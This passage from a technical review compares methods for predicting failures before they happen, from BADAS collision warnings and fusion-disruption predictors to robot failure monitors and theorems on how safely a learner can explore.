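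The new model also had a shorter lead time. On a separate set of 888 clips of rare situations, BADAS-2.0 warned of 91.3% of events, with an average lead time of 1.31 seconds. A much smaller version warned of 85.5%, with an average of 1.46 seconds. Goldshmidt and colleagues explain that the small model catches only obvious dangers, which tend to develop slowly, while the larger model also catches some that appear at the last moment, which lower its average. Counting each missed event as a lead time of zero, as Zhao and colleagues do, gives averages of 1.20 seconds for the larger model and 1.25 for the smaller, reducing the gap from 0.15 to 0.05 seconds.

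Some dangers appear too late for any predictor to give much warning. BADAS-2.0 warned of only 79% of events involving animals, with an average lead time of 0.84 seconds. Its developers attribute part of the shortfall to animals that run into the road with almost no warning.

Computing time also reduces the lead time. BADAS-1.0 took 2.5 seconds to process one window, most of it spent preparing the video, so a warning based on what a person would notice 1.70 seconds before impact would arrive after the crash. BADAS-2.0 takes about 0.035 seconds on a data-centre processor.

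### Tests by other groups and on other tasks

Nexar supplied the training data, most of the test data and the researchers for both papers. Three of the researchers have since retested the models at another company, Empiric Earth. *BADAS-3.0* (Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini, 2026) reports that the AP of BADAS-2.0 on Nexar's clips falls from 0.940 to 0.876 when the model scores a series of overlapping windows instead of one window per clip. A predictor in a car has to score a continuous stream, so the lower figure is closer to real use.

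The retest also changes the comparison between versions. *Beyond the Beep* reported an AP of 0.999 for BADAS-2.0 on DoTA and compared it with the 0.95 that BADAS-1.0 had scored in 2025. In the later comparison, BADAS-1.0 scored 0.998 on the same dataset, so most of the apparent improvement seems to come from a change in the test procedure.

In *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, Zhou (2026) of the University of Sydney trained a different video network from BADAS and reached an average AP of about 0.75 on Nexar's public data. Nexar's figure for BADAS-Open is 0.86. The networks, training and possibly the choice of test clips differed, so the gap doesn't show that Nexar's figure is wrong.

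Zhou also found that the network's middle layers carried the clearest information about motion, such as whether objects were approaching or retreating, while its last layers best separated collisions from safe driving. Merging similar information from neighbouring moments halved the computation and barely changed AP. Removing parts of the network shifted its scores before it damaged their ranking, so a smaller model can keep its AP and still give more false alarms if the alarm threshold isn't changed.

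A warning also has to lead to the right action. BADAS-3.0 is a driving model that estimates risk and plans a path. Its developers tested the planned path on videos of 100 real collisions and near-collisions, cutting each video at the last point when the driver could have avoided the event. For 89 of these events, they added an earlier, hazard-free clip from the same video. To pass, a planner had to avoid the collision without braking hard or swerving in the hazard-free clip.

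Always braking at 6 m/s² avoided 98 of the 100 incidents but failed 93% of the hazard-free clips. BADAS-3.0 passed 39% of the pairs, and the best of the other planners passed 18%. The drivers in the recordings passed 45%, which was possible because some of the incidents were near misses. BADAS-3.0's risk score had an AP of 0.949 on Nexar's clips, which shows that ranking dangerous videos is much easier than responding to them correctly.

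The team ran a similar test on simulated scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme. For this test, it defined the last chance as the final moment when braking at 6 m/s² would prevent a collision. For the braking car, that is the 33.3-metre mark. At the last chance, BADAS-3.0 passed 15% of the pairs with one camera and 19% with three cameras, which gave a wider view. In both tests, the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the planned movement.

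### Warnings from general-purpose video assistants

Models that can discuss any video might seem able to warn of a collision without special training. Cui, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention*, tested 12 of them on Nexar videos. Each model received one new frame per second and had to decide whether to warn or stay silent. A correct warning scored

e^(−0.05 × seconds from the annotated alert time)

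and the score was divided by the number of warnings, to penalise repetition. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna did best, with an average of 56 out of 100 when early warnings scored zero and 75 when they counted.

Other models warned too often or too rarely. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave three or more warnings in 53 of 100 videos, while MMDuet2, a model designed to respond without being prompted, never gave one. Cui and colleagues then trained a small model on 600 accident examples. It scored 88 when early warnings counted but only 33 when they didn't, so most of its warnings came before the annotators saw any danger.

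These scores are a poor guide to safety because the formula hardly penalises delay. A warning 1.6 seconds after the alert time, when the average collision in Nexar's data is already happening, scores 0.92. MMDuet2's score of zero also implies that the test contains no uneventful drives, since silence would have been correct on such drives. The test therefore can't measure how many false alarms an assistant would give in an hour of normal driving.

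### Plasma disruptions

A tokamak is a fusion reactor that holds plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. In a disruption, the confinement fails within milliseconds. The heat strikes the walls, and the collapsing electric current puts large forces on the reactor's structure. With enough warning, a control system can limit the damage by injecting gas or frozen pellets to spread the heat more evenly, but the experiment still ends.

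In *Predicting disruptive instabilities in controlled fusion plasmas through deep learning*, Kates-Harbeck, Svyatkovskiy and Tang (2019) trained a recurrent network on measurements from past experiments. They required a warning at least 30 milliseconds before the disruption, to leave time for the injection. Fusion researchers usually count false alarms per discharge (one run of the machine) instead of per hour. An alarm is false if it sounds in a discharge that would have ended normally.

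The network could also predict disruptions on a machine it had not trained on. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues trained it on data from DIII-D in California and tested it on the larger Joint European Torus in England. They regard such transfer as crucial because a large reactor has to avoid the disruptions it would need as training data.

Each disruption does more damage in a larger reactor. If a reactor doubles in every dimension, its volume grows eightfold but its wall area only fourfold. At the same plasma pressure, each square metre of wall then has to absorb twice as much heat. Research machines have survived hundreds of recorded disruptions, but a power-producing reactor might need long repairs after a few, before it had collected enough examples to train a predictor from scratch.

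A new reactor can still collect plenty of normal discharges. Zhu, Rea and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid deep-learning architecture for general disruption prediction across multiple tokamaks*, found that normal behaviour is specific to each machine, but disruptions share features across machines. They predicted disruptions well on EAST, a Chinese tokamak, using thousands of its normal discharges, only 20 of its disruptions, and records from two American machines. A large reactor may not be able to withstand even 20 disruptions, and nobody can check beforehand whether its disruptions will resemble those on smaller machines.

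A longer lead time makes it possible to prevent a disruption rather than just reduce its damage. Tearing instabilities, in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect, are a leading cause of disruptions. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Jaemin Seo and colleagues (2024) trained a network on past DIII-D experiments to predict how likely these instabilities were, then trained a controller in a simulation built from that network. The controller was rewarded for higher plasma pressure when the predicted risk was below a threshold, and penalised when the risk was above it.

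The controller then ran on the real machine, where it adjusted the heating and the shape of the plasma. It kept the predicted risk below the threshold while maintaining high performance. Princeton University, where much of the team worked, said the system could forecast an instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead, ten times the minimum warning needed to inject gas. The experiments showed that this kind of control is possible, but they covered too few discharges to establish how often it prevents disruptions.

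Building known physics into a model can reduce the data it needs. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) combined physical equations with a neural network to model how a Swiss tokamak shuts down, a phase in which instabilities are common. They used 311 discharges, only five of them in the high-performance conditions that matter most for a reactor. A learner used the model to plan shutdowns that stay away from known instability limits, and the plans improved several measures of performance on the real machine. The researchers supplied those limits, so the learner didn't need to cause disruptions to find them.

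### When a warning prevents the failure

A successful warning changes the record engineers use to judge it. Suppose 100 dangerous situations would each end in a crash if nobody intervened. A predictor warns of 90 of them and raises 10 false alarms. Drivers respond to the warnings and prevent 80 crashes.

Only 10 of the 100 recorded alarms were now followed by a crash, so the predictor's precision appears to be 10%, although 90% of its alarms were correct. Its recall appears to be 50%, because it warned of only 10 of the 20 crashes that still happened, although it detected 90% of the dangers. Both estimates fall further as drivers prevent more of the crashes they are warned about.

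Retraining on this record can start the same cycle of forgetting and crashing as in learned controllers, because the 80 prevented crashes are now labeled "no failure". Hospital records have the same problem, since a patient whom doctors saved from sepsis counts as a survivor.

Nexar avoids part of the problem by labeling near-collisions as positive examples. If only actual collisions counted as positive, 350 of the 750 dangerous videos in the public dataset would be labeled safe. But annotators have to judge whether a crash was close, and they will miss cases in which an early warning led the driver to brake so gently that nothing looked dangerous. Nexar's cameras may not save those cases, because they record only after a sudden change in speed.

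A more reliable check is to withhold some warnings at random. If engineers withheld 10 of the 100 warnings in the example, about nine crashes would follow, revealing the true precision of 90%. But drivers would have prevented about eight of those crashes if warned. Withholding warnings is acceptable in a simulator and perhaps on a small research tokamak, but not on a public road.

When the plasma stays stable under Jaemin Seo and colleagues' controller, it is likewise unclear whether the controller prevented an instability or there was no danger. Researchers can compare the result with similar discharges run without the controller if their machine can survive the disruptions. On a large reactor, each comparison discharge could cause the damage the controller is meant to prevent.

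## Robot failure monitors trained with few failures or none

A robot arm that drops a cup does far less damage than a plasma disruption, so researchers can record many such failures. But a general-purpose robot may be given a task that it has no record of failing. *SAFE* (2025) reports that vision-language-action models, which follow written instructions, succeed 80–90% of the time on tasks they trained on and 30–60% on new ones. Nobody can collect failures for every new instruction in advance, and trying to do so near people or expensive equipment would be dangerous.

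Researchers therefore leave the trained policy unchanged and add a monitor, a separate and usually much smaller network that scores the risk of failure at every step. When the score exceeds a threshold, the robot can stop, try again or ask for help.

In this research, a failure usually means that the robot didn't complete its task in the time allowed, and the label covers the whole attempt. Suppose a robot has 500 steps to put a carrot in a bowl, grasps the carrot properly at step 150 and drops it at step 300. The whole attempt is labeled "failed", which doesn't show when the robot dropped the carrot.

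### Training on successes and failures

The monitor in *SAFE* uses the policy's internal features, which are the numbers in its last layer just before it turns them into movements. When a policy was failing, its features fell in the same region across different tasks. In one run, they entered that region when the robot dropped a pot. A monitor that detects this region might therefore work on tasks it was not trained on.

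One version of the monitor converts the features at each step into a number between 0 and 1 and adds up the numbers so far. Another uses a recurrent network. Both learn from labels that cover a whole run, so training raises the score at every step of a failed run and lowers it at every step of a successful one. The carrot robot's good grasp therefore counts as a failure. But similar grasps also occur in successful runs, so if half the runs fail, the recurrent version should score these grasps near 0.5. Its score can approach 1 only when the failed run starts to look different from successful ones.

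*SAFE* tests its monitor on pairs of runs, one failed and one successful, by counting how often the failed run gets the higher score. In simulation, the better version of the monitor scored the failed run higher in 78% of pairs on unseen tasks, compared with 74% for the best alternative, which measured distances between features. On familiar tasks, the best versions of both reached 81–82%. The test uses the highest score at any point in a run, so an alarm at the last step counts as much as an early one.

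The real-robot test used a Franka arm and 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task. Three tasks at a time were held out of training. One version of the monitor ranked runs better than any alternative, and the other did about as well as a simple distance measure. In the examples shown, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or as an object slipped from the gripper, so the monitor was detecting failures more than predicting them.

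### Training on successes alone

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a monitor that needs no examples of failure. It raises an alarm only when both the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are uncertain.

FIPER uses two networks to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce the first network's output on observations from successful runs. Their outputs are similar on observations like those and tend to differ on new ones, so a larger difference indicates a less familiar observation.

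FIPER measures uncertainty by drawing many plans from the policy, which generates them partly at random. It sorts the planned movements into bins and calculates their entropy. The spread of the plans alone would be misleading because it can be large even when every plan is sensible, for example when 8 of 16 plans go left around an obstacle and 8 go right. Two bins of eight have an entropy of only 1 bit, while 16 plans scattered over 16 bins have an entropy of 4 bits.

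FIPER adds up each measure over a short window of recent steps, because a robot can often recover from one odd moment. Römer and colleagues found that adding up another monitor's scores over the whole run detected failures late, and mostly because failed runs last longer. One version of the monitor in *SAFE* also uses a running total, so it may benefit from failed runs being longer.

They tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. It learned from 50 successful runs of each simulated task and only ten of each real one. They compared monitors mainly by a score that gives more credit for earlier correct alarms. FIPER averaged 65%, and the best existing method averaged 60%. They also report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raise no false alarm. Guessing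 would score 50%. FIPER averaged 78%, catching 91% of failures and raising false alarms in 35% of successful runs.

On the real robots, balanced accuracy was 85% for the pretzel and 96% for the chair. On average, the alarms came 33% of the way through the time allowed for the pretzel and 27% for the chair. Alarm times are measured from the start of the run, so they don't show how long before the failure the alarms came.

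The tests suited a detector of unfamiliar situations, because the team caused failures by changing block sizes, target positions or the rope's initial shape. They also chose the window length and threshold type that scored best on the same five tasks, which probably makes every method's results somewhat optimistic.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Both monitors set their alarm thresholds with conformal prediction, which some latent safety filters also use. Suppose a designer records 19 successful runs and notes the highest risk score in each. The two largest of these are 0.71 and 0.62, and the designer sets the threshold at 0.62.

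If a new successful run resembles the other 19, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 0.62 only if it takes one of the top two places. The probability of a false alarm during the run is therefore 2/20, or 10%. In general, with n successful runs and a false-alarm limit of α, the threshold is the kth-lowest of the highest scores, where

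k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With ten runs, as in FIPER's real-robot tests, the lowest limit this method can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 runs.

The 10% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the designer might have collected. About one set in 12 would give a threshold with a false-alarm rate above 20%.

The guarantee also requires the new runs to come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. *SAFE* calibrates on familiar tasks and tests on unseen ones, where the guarantee no longer applies.

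Conformal prediction on successful runs does not limit how many failures a monitor misses. For example, a monitor that always gives a score of zero never raises a false alarm but misses every failure. The monitor in *SAFE* learns from failures but has the same limitation, because it sets its threshold using only successes.

The threshold must also account for every step of a run. If a designer sets a separate threshold for each step, each with a 5% false-alarm target, a long successful run has many chances to cross one. FIPER's best results came from per-step thresholds, which its false-alarm theorem does not cover. The target false-alarm rates ranged from 1% to 10%, but FIPER raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. With a threshold that the theorem covers, that rate fell to 16%, but FIPER caught only 72% of failures. Its average alarm also came later, at 47% of the time allowed instead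 of 30%. The 16% rate still exceeded the targets, probably because the tests included successful runs in altered conditions.

### Finding the decisive moment

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train a monitor to find the important part of a failed run from its whole-attempt label. They compare a failed run with a successful one and minimise

max(0, m − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run)

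where m is the gap they want between the two. Suppose the carrot run peaks at 0.8 when the carrot falls, and a successful run peaks at 0.3 when the gripper hesitates. With m = 1, the loss is 0.5. Training raises the 0.8 and lowers the 0.3, and it doesn't directly change the score for the good grasp.

A second loss treats the sharpest rise in a failed run's score as the start of the failure and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. On its own, this loss gave a balanced accuracy of only about 60%, because the sharpest rise is uninformative until the scores already reflect failure.

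In simulation, Park and colleagues' monitor reached 83% balanced accuracy on unseen tasks with the OpenVLA policy and 89% with the π₀ policy. The better version of *SAFE*, an older monitor, scored 78% and 80%. On a real xArm 6 robot, their monitor scored 91% on unseen cube tasks and 97% on unseen kitchen tasks, while *SAFE* scored 80% and 88%. On familiar cube tasks, *SAFE* scored slightly higher, at 99% against 97%.

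In simulated videos, the alarms came close to the moment that GPT-5.2, a general-purpose AI model, marked as the start of the failure. That may be soon enough to restart a frozen robot, but too late to save a falling cup. The training method partly explains the timing, since a score is likely to peak where the failure is easiest to recognise, usually after it has begun.

### Judging an action before the robot takes it

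The monitor in *ReAP* is meant to detect failures earlier by scoring the robot's planned actions before the robot carries them out. A detector first learns to score camera images. A predictor then estimates how the detector's internal summary of the scene will change after the next few actions, and the detector scores the predicted summary. The monitor raises an alarm if either the current score or the predicted one is too high.

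*ReAP* compares alarm times with approximate failure times that another AI model marked in simulated videos. The table gives averages over five false-alarm targets from 5% to 25%. The last column covers only the failures that each monitor caught.

| Policy | Monitor | Failures caught | Balanced accuracy | Average alarm, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | *ReAP* | 61 of 75 | 77% | 8.1% before the failure |
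| OpenVLA | *SAFE* | 37 of 75 | 69% | 5.0% after |
| OpenVLA | FIPER | 51 of 75 | 81% | 48.7% after |
| π₀ | *ReAP* | 47 of 60 | 87% | 4.5% before the failure |
| π₀ | *SAFE* | 51 of 60 | 87% | 1.9% after |
| π₀ | FIPER | 51 of 60 | 87% | 17.7% after |

A failed run lasted 535 frames, so the new monitor's average lead was about 43 frames with OpenVLA and 24 with π₀. Some of these early alarms may be false alarms in runs that happened to fail later. The comparison also puts FIPER at a disadvantage, because OpenVLA normally produces one action at a time and the team had to construct a set of random alternatives.

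Predicting consequences probably explains little of the lead. With OpenVLA, the predictor looks only one step ahead, far less than 43 frames. With π₀, looking ten steps ahead instead of one hardly changed accuracy or average alarm time. The training labels, which rise steadily through a failed run, made a much larger difference. When the team labelled every step of a failed run as 1, the detector's average alarm time moved from 45% to 95% of the way through the run, counting missed failures as alarms at the end.

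The planned actions contain useful information. When the researchers replaced each plan with one from another run of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%.

Accepting an alarm from either part also weakens the false-alarm limit. If each part has a limit of 15%, the two together can raise false alarms in up to 30% of successful runs. In one experiment with OpenVLA and a 15% target, they raised false alarms in 21 of 75 successful runs, or 28%. FIPER avoids this problem because it raises an alarm only when both of its measures cross their thresholds.

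On a real two-armed robot, the monitor's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. SAFE scored 69%, 89% and 68%, and FIPER scored 51%, 76% and 80%. With only 40 test runs per task, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The team recorded the alarms without letting them affect the robot, and these results do not include lead times.

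### Training only on what comes before a failure

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that training a monitor on steps after a failure teaches it to recognize, for example, a dropped carrot instead of a carrot about to drop. They therefore discard everything after the failure begins and label the earlier steps of the failed run as dangerous. This requires knowing when each failure began, so they used an AI model to mark the time and type of each failure from video, for about one cent per failed run.

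Their measure is the share of failures caught at or before the marked time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. An alarm unrelated to failure would score at most 20%. On simulated tasks requiring a skill absent from training, the new monitor scored 39%, compared with 30% for the recurrent version of the *SAFE* monitor. On new tasks with familiar skills, both scored 40%.

The real-robot results were much weaker. In tests on eight tasks, with one held out at a time, the new monitor scored 48% on familiar tasks and 26% on unseen ones. On unseen tasks, the recurrent *SAFE* monitor scored 25%, so neither monitor gave much more early warning than chance.

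The monitor also assigns each predicted failure to one of ten types, such as a bad grasp, a bad placement or a lack of progress. A robot could then try again after a bad grasp and stop after a more dangerous failure. On unseen tasks, the monitor's balanced accuracy was up to 79% higher in simulation than that of always guessing the most common type, but only 8% higher on the real robot. Always guessing the most common type has a balanced accuracy of 10% if all ten types occur, so these gains correspond to about 18% in simulation and 11% on the real robot.

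In two demonstrations, an alarm paused the policy, a correction moved the gripper towards the right place, and the policy then completed the task. Podolinsky and colleagues present these as examples and did not measure how often such corrections work.

### Limiting missed failures as well

A designer can also limit how many failures the monitor misses if the calibration data includes some failures. Podolinsky and colleagues test a range of thresholds and keep only those that meet a false-alarm target and an early-detection target with 90% confidence.

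Suppose the calibration data contain 30 failures and the designer wants to catch at least 60% of them early. A threshold that catches exactly 60% in the long run has about a 9% chance of catching 22 or more of the 30. If a threshold catches 22, the designer can therefore be 90% confident that its long-run rate is at least 60%. Testing several thresholds requires a somewhat stricter standard.

In 4 to 7 of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the targets, no threshold passed, which was a sign to the designer that the monitor wasn't good enough. When a threshold did pass, the monitor met both targets in every experiment on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, where the guarantee doesn't apply, it met the false-alarm target in 40–86% of experiments and the early-detection target in 57–90%.

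Knowing both rates also gives a lower limit on the probability that an alarm is correct:

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

where π is the share of runs that fail, β is the guaranteed detection rate and α is the false-alarm limit. If half of all runs fail, β is 60% and α is 30%, at least 67% of alarms are correct. If only one run in 1,000 fails, the guaranteed share drops to 0.2%. The same monitor therefore becomes much less useful as the policy improves.

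### Failures that look familiar

A monitor trained only on successes can detect a failure only if it looks different from a success. Suppose the training data include a car travelling at 20 m/s that braked 34 metres from an obstacle and just managed to stop. A car still coasting at that speed at 33 metres can no longer stop in time, but its state differs from the successful one by only a metre. If the difference becomes obvious only at 25 metres, the collision has already been certain for more than 8 metres. Examples of crashes in which the car began braking at 33 metres would help a learner place the boundary between states where the car can still stop and states where it can't.

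Robots make similar mistakes. In one demonstration by Podolinsky and colleagues, a robot was supposed to put a bowl in the left compartment of a drainer but was about to put it in the right one. The bowl, the drainer and the movement could all look normal. FIPER would raise no alarm if the scene was familiar or the policy was confident in its wrong plan. A gripper that closes just beside an object can also look normal until it lifts without the object.

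On familiar tasks, training on failure examples often leads to earlier alarms without improving accuracy. *ReAP* compares its new monitor with FIPER in four simulated settings. FIPER had higher balanced accuracy in two and about the same in a third, but its alarms came later in all three. Failure examples seem to have mattered more in the fourth, which used the Fast-WAM policy. There, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 60% and the new monitor's was 78%.

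The evidence on unseen tasks is mixed. Podolinsky and colleagues tested a distance measure that compares each step with recorded successes and failures. Its early-detection score was 71% on familiar skills but 16% on new ones, so even with examples of failure it mostly recognised situations close to its training data. In *ReAP*'s test on unseen tasks, a novelty detector trained only on successes reached 66% balanced accuracy, compared with 65% for the *SAFE* monitor and 68% for the paper's new monitor.

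Novelty detection can still help with kinds of failure that nobody has recorded. A monitor trained on dropped cups may give a low failure score when a gripper is crushing a cup, while a novelty detector may at least flag the cup's unfamiliar shape.

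## How many failures a learner must cause without prior knowledge

A learner that survives its failures can find every unsafe action in a limited number of trials. If a single failure is fatal, the learner needs another source of information, such as a person it can ask or a first action known to be safe. Several theorems describe how much each kind of learner must risk and what it must assume.

### Machines that cause damage

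*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) begins with a row of slot machines, some of which can harm the player. After each pull, the player learns only whether the machine caused damage. A player who wants to avoid all damage should abandon a machine the first time it causes any, and so will never abandon a harmless one. A machine that causes damage on 1% of pulls will last 100 pulls on average. Exposure counts every pull of an unsafe machine, so the player's average exposure to this one is 100, although it causes damage only once.

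Tolerating some damage makes the problem much harder. If the player accepts machines that cause damage on up to 10% of pulls, one harmful pull no longer proves that a machine is unsafe. Castellano and colleagues therefore use a test that adds up the evidence after each pull and rejects the machine once it is strong enough. If the player wants to keep at least 95% of the machines with damage rates of 5% or less, finding each unsafe machine takes at most 146 pulls on average. Extending the same protection to machines with rates up to 9% raises that limit to about 5,000 pulls, because rates of 9% and 10% are hard to tell apart.

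### Marking unsafe actions backwards

For a car, the decision that makes a crash unavoidable comes long before the crash. Castellano and colleagues therefore keep a table with an entry B(s, a), called the barrier, for each pair of a state and an action. Every entry starts at 0. After taking action a in state s, the learner observes the next state s′ and a damage signal d, which is 1 for damage and 0 otherwise. It then makes the update

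B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + maxₐ′ B(s′, a′)

Since log 1 is 0 and log 0 is −∞, an entry either stays at 0 or falls permanently to −∞. It falls if the action causes damage or leads to a state where every entry is already −∞.

Suppose the car is 1 metre from the obstacle at 20 m/s. Every action leads to a crash within one step, so the learner marks each action after trying it once. From 3 metres away, every action leads to a state where all actions are already marked, so the learner can mark the actions at 3 metres without another crash. By repeating this process, the learner can mark actions as far back as 33 metres from the obstacle.

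Castellano, Min and others later used almost the same equation in their 2024 method for learning without a discount. Unlike that method, the table doesn't need examples of safe actions, because it starts with every pair rated safe and changes a rating only on evidence.

Under the table's very strict definition, a pair is unsafe if no later policy can reduce the risk of damage to zero. If a car's brakes have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing permanently at each step, every action is unsafe while the car is moving towards the obstacle, however far away it is. Castellano and colleagues also treat a version that allows a fixed number of failures per trip, by including the number still allowed in the state.

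### The number of trials

The analysis assumes that the learner can put the system into any state, try one action and observe one step. The learner chooses at random among the pairs it has not yet marked. On average, it finds every unsafe pair within

(L + 1) × (|S||A|/ρ) × log(|S||A| + 1)

trials. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of any transition. The lag L is the number of layers of unsafe states. In the first layer, every action can cause damage immediately. In the second, every action can lead to the first layer, and so on. For a car that never exceeds 20 m/s, L is about 33.

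A learner choosing among all pairs tries any particular one about once in |S||A| trials. The outcome that reveals the danger may have a probability of only ρ, so finding that pair can take |S||A|/ρ trials on average. The logarithm appears because the last few unsafe pairs take a long time to find. The factor L + 1 appears because the proof analyses a slower learner that must finish one layer before it starts the next.

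With 1,000 pairs and ρ = 0.01, the bound is about 690,000 trials at lag 0 and 23 million at lag 33. Castellano and colleagues call this bound loose. Their proof contains a tighter version that counts the pairs in each layer separately. If the 1,000 pairs divide evenly among 34 layers, the tighter bound is about 13.5 million trials.

Castellano and colleagues compare their bound with a standard one for learning the best policy, which would take many more trials. With a discount of 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and an allowed error of 1 in the value of each state, the standard bound is about a million trials per pair, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 3,400 for the barrier learner. The gap arises because estimating a value requires averaging many outcomes, whereas a single crash proves that an action can cause one.

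Most of these trials don't end in failure. The learner never repeats a pair that has caused damage, so each pair causes damage at most once. Suppose the car's only possible states are 10,000 combinations of distance (up to 100 metres) and speed (up to 20 m/s), with ten braking levels and no randomness. The bound is then 39 million trials. But only about 1% of the states are within one step of the obstacle, so at most about 1,000 trials end in a crash.

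### Why real machines need more

The figure of 1,000 crashes assumes that someone can lift the car out of danger after each step, which is easy in a simulator. On a road, a car that tests its brakes 30 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s will hit it, so every trip with an unsafe action ends in a crash.

The learner also needs a finite list of states, and a coarse list can make it far too cautious. Suppose it treats all distances within the same 5-metre band as one distance, and all speeds from 19 to 21 m/s as one speed. In the nearest band, any action can cause a crash, because the car may be only 1 metre from the obstacle. In the next band, a car at the near edge enters the nearest band after one step, and braking for that step only slows it from 20 to 19.4 m/s, which counts as the same speed. The learner therefore marks every action in both bands as unsafe. The same reasoning applies to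 each band further out, so the learner eventually treats driving at 20 m/s as unsafe even a kilometre from the obstacle.

A finer grid reduces this problem but adds states. The number of trials grows with the number of states, and so does the bound on total failures in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*.

Rare failures take many trials to learn here too. If ρ is one in a million, 1,000 pairs take up to 6.9 billion trials even without lag. The learner also can't tell when it has finished, because an action that has never caused damage may be safe or may fail too rarely to have caused any yet. Knowing how many trials are enough requires a lower limit for ρ, which is itself prior knowledge.

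Castellano and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot moving at 0.5 m/s in a 5-metre square with an obstacle in the middle. They divided its positions, headings and actions into 28,224 combinations and used two million episodes of up to 100 steps to learn the barrier. They then gave the barrier to a second learner that had to reach a goal. It succeeded in all 100 test runs at each stage of training, while an ordinary learner succeeded in 49 after both 20,000 and 50,000 episodes. But this comparison leaves out the two million episodes used to learn the barrier. The robot with the barrier also kept farther from the obstacle than it had to, possibly because the grid used to divide up its positions had squares about 24 centimetres wide.

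### When one failure is fatal

Trial and error can't work if the first failure ends everything, because the learner has no way to know whether an untried action is excellent or disastrous. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the learner a mentor. At each of T steps, the learner observes a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The mentor responds only when asked, whereas the people in Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiments watched every frame.

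Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, which the learner never observes. The learner's chance of surviving all T steps is the product of these probabilities. It should survive almost as often as the mentor would, and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor should fall towards zero as T grows.

Plaut and colleagues prove that if a learner asks its mentor questions on a share of steps that falls towards zero, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some environments, even though the mentor is perfectly safe there.

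In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the learner has two possible actions. The proof divides the range into equal sections. In each section, one action is always safe, and the other is slightly dangerous in the middle and harmless at the edges. Because both actions are harmless at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without a sudden jump in risk. An answer about one section therefore provides no information about the others.

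Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. At least 90% of the sections never get a question, and in those the learner has to guess. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times. If the dangerous action has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at the middle of a section, the average chance over the section is 1 in 40,000. The wrong guesses would then cause 11.25 catastrophes on average, so the learner has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of causing none.

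A learner could escape this particular trap by asking once in each section, which means asking on only 1% of steps. The theorem is about the worst case, so it uses more sections than there are questions. But there can't be too many sections, because the danger has to rise and fall within each one at a limited rate, so narrower sections are less dangerous. With a million sections, even a learner that was wrong at every step would have at least a 60% chance of surviving.

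### Mentors with simple rules

Few real hazards are this irregular. The braking car has one boundary at each speed, and a mentor might follow a rule such as "brake below 38 metres". Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner can succeed if it is given a set of possible rules that is simple enough to learn and includes the mentor's rule.

One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations that the rules can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "brake below x metres", the VC dimension is 1. No such rule brakes at 50 metres but coasts at 40, so the rules can't label two distances in every possible way. In the impossibility proof, each section can have its own safe action, so the VC dimension grows with the number of sections.

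The learner gives each candidate rule a weight. On randomly chosen steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the rules that were wrong. On other steps, it picks a rule at random, favouring those with high weights. It takes the rule's action only if the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the check against the mentor's past actions limits how dangerous each one can be. Together they bring the total extra risk of catastrophe towards zero as T grows.

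The check works only if actions that are safe in one situation are nearly as safe in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization and write it as

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ c × (distance between x and x′)

where μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, π is the mentor's rule and c is a constant. Without this assumption, a single mistake could be fatal anywhere, and the learner would fail even with a simple set of rules.

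In the car example, catastrophe means entering an unavoidable-failure state, so lag doesn't matter. At 20 m/s, coasting for one more step is fatal below 35.3 metres. If the mentor coasts only above 38 metres, its nearest example of coasting is 2.7 metres from the first place where coasting is fatal. A learner that copies the mentor only from examples less than 2 metres away will never coast where it is fatal. Cautious mentors are easier to learn from safely because they leave a larger gap. A mentor who coasts until 35.4 metres is just as safe, but leaves a gap of only 10 centimetres.

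This learner uses no failure signal, so it doesn't need to cause any failures to learn. But its safety is measured against the mentor's, so the learner may crash if the mentor does.

### Choices with lasting consequences

In the 2024 theorem, the learner's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. A robot also has to do its job, and an early choice can permanently rule out good outcomes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to this case. Its learner gets one attempt with no resets, and it may never encounter the same state twice. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so a learner could eventually ask about all of them.

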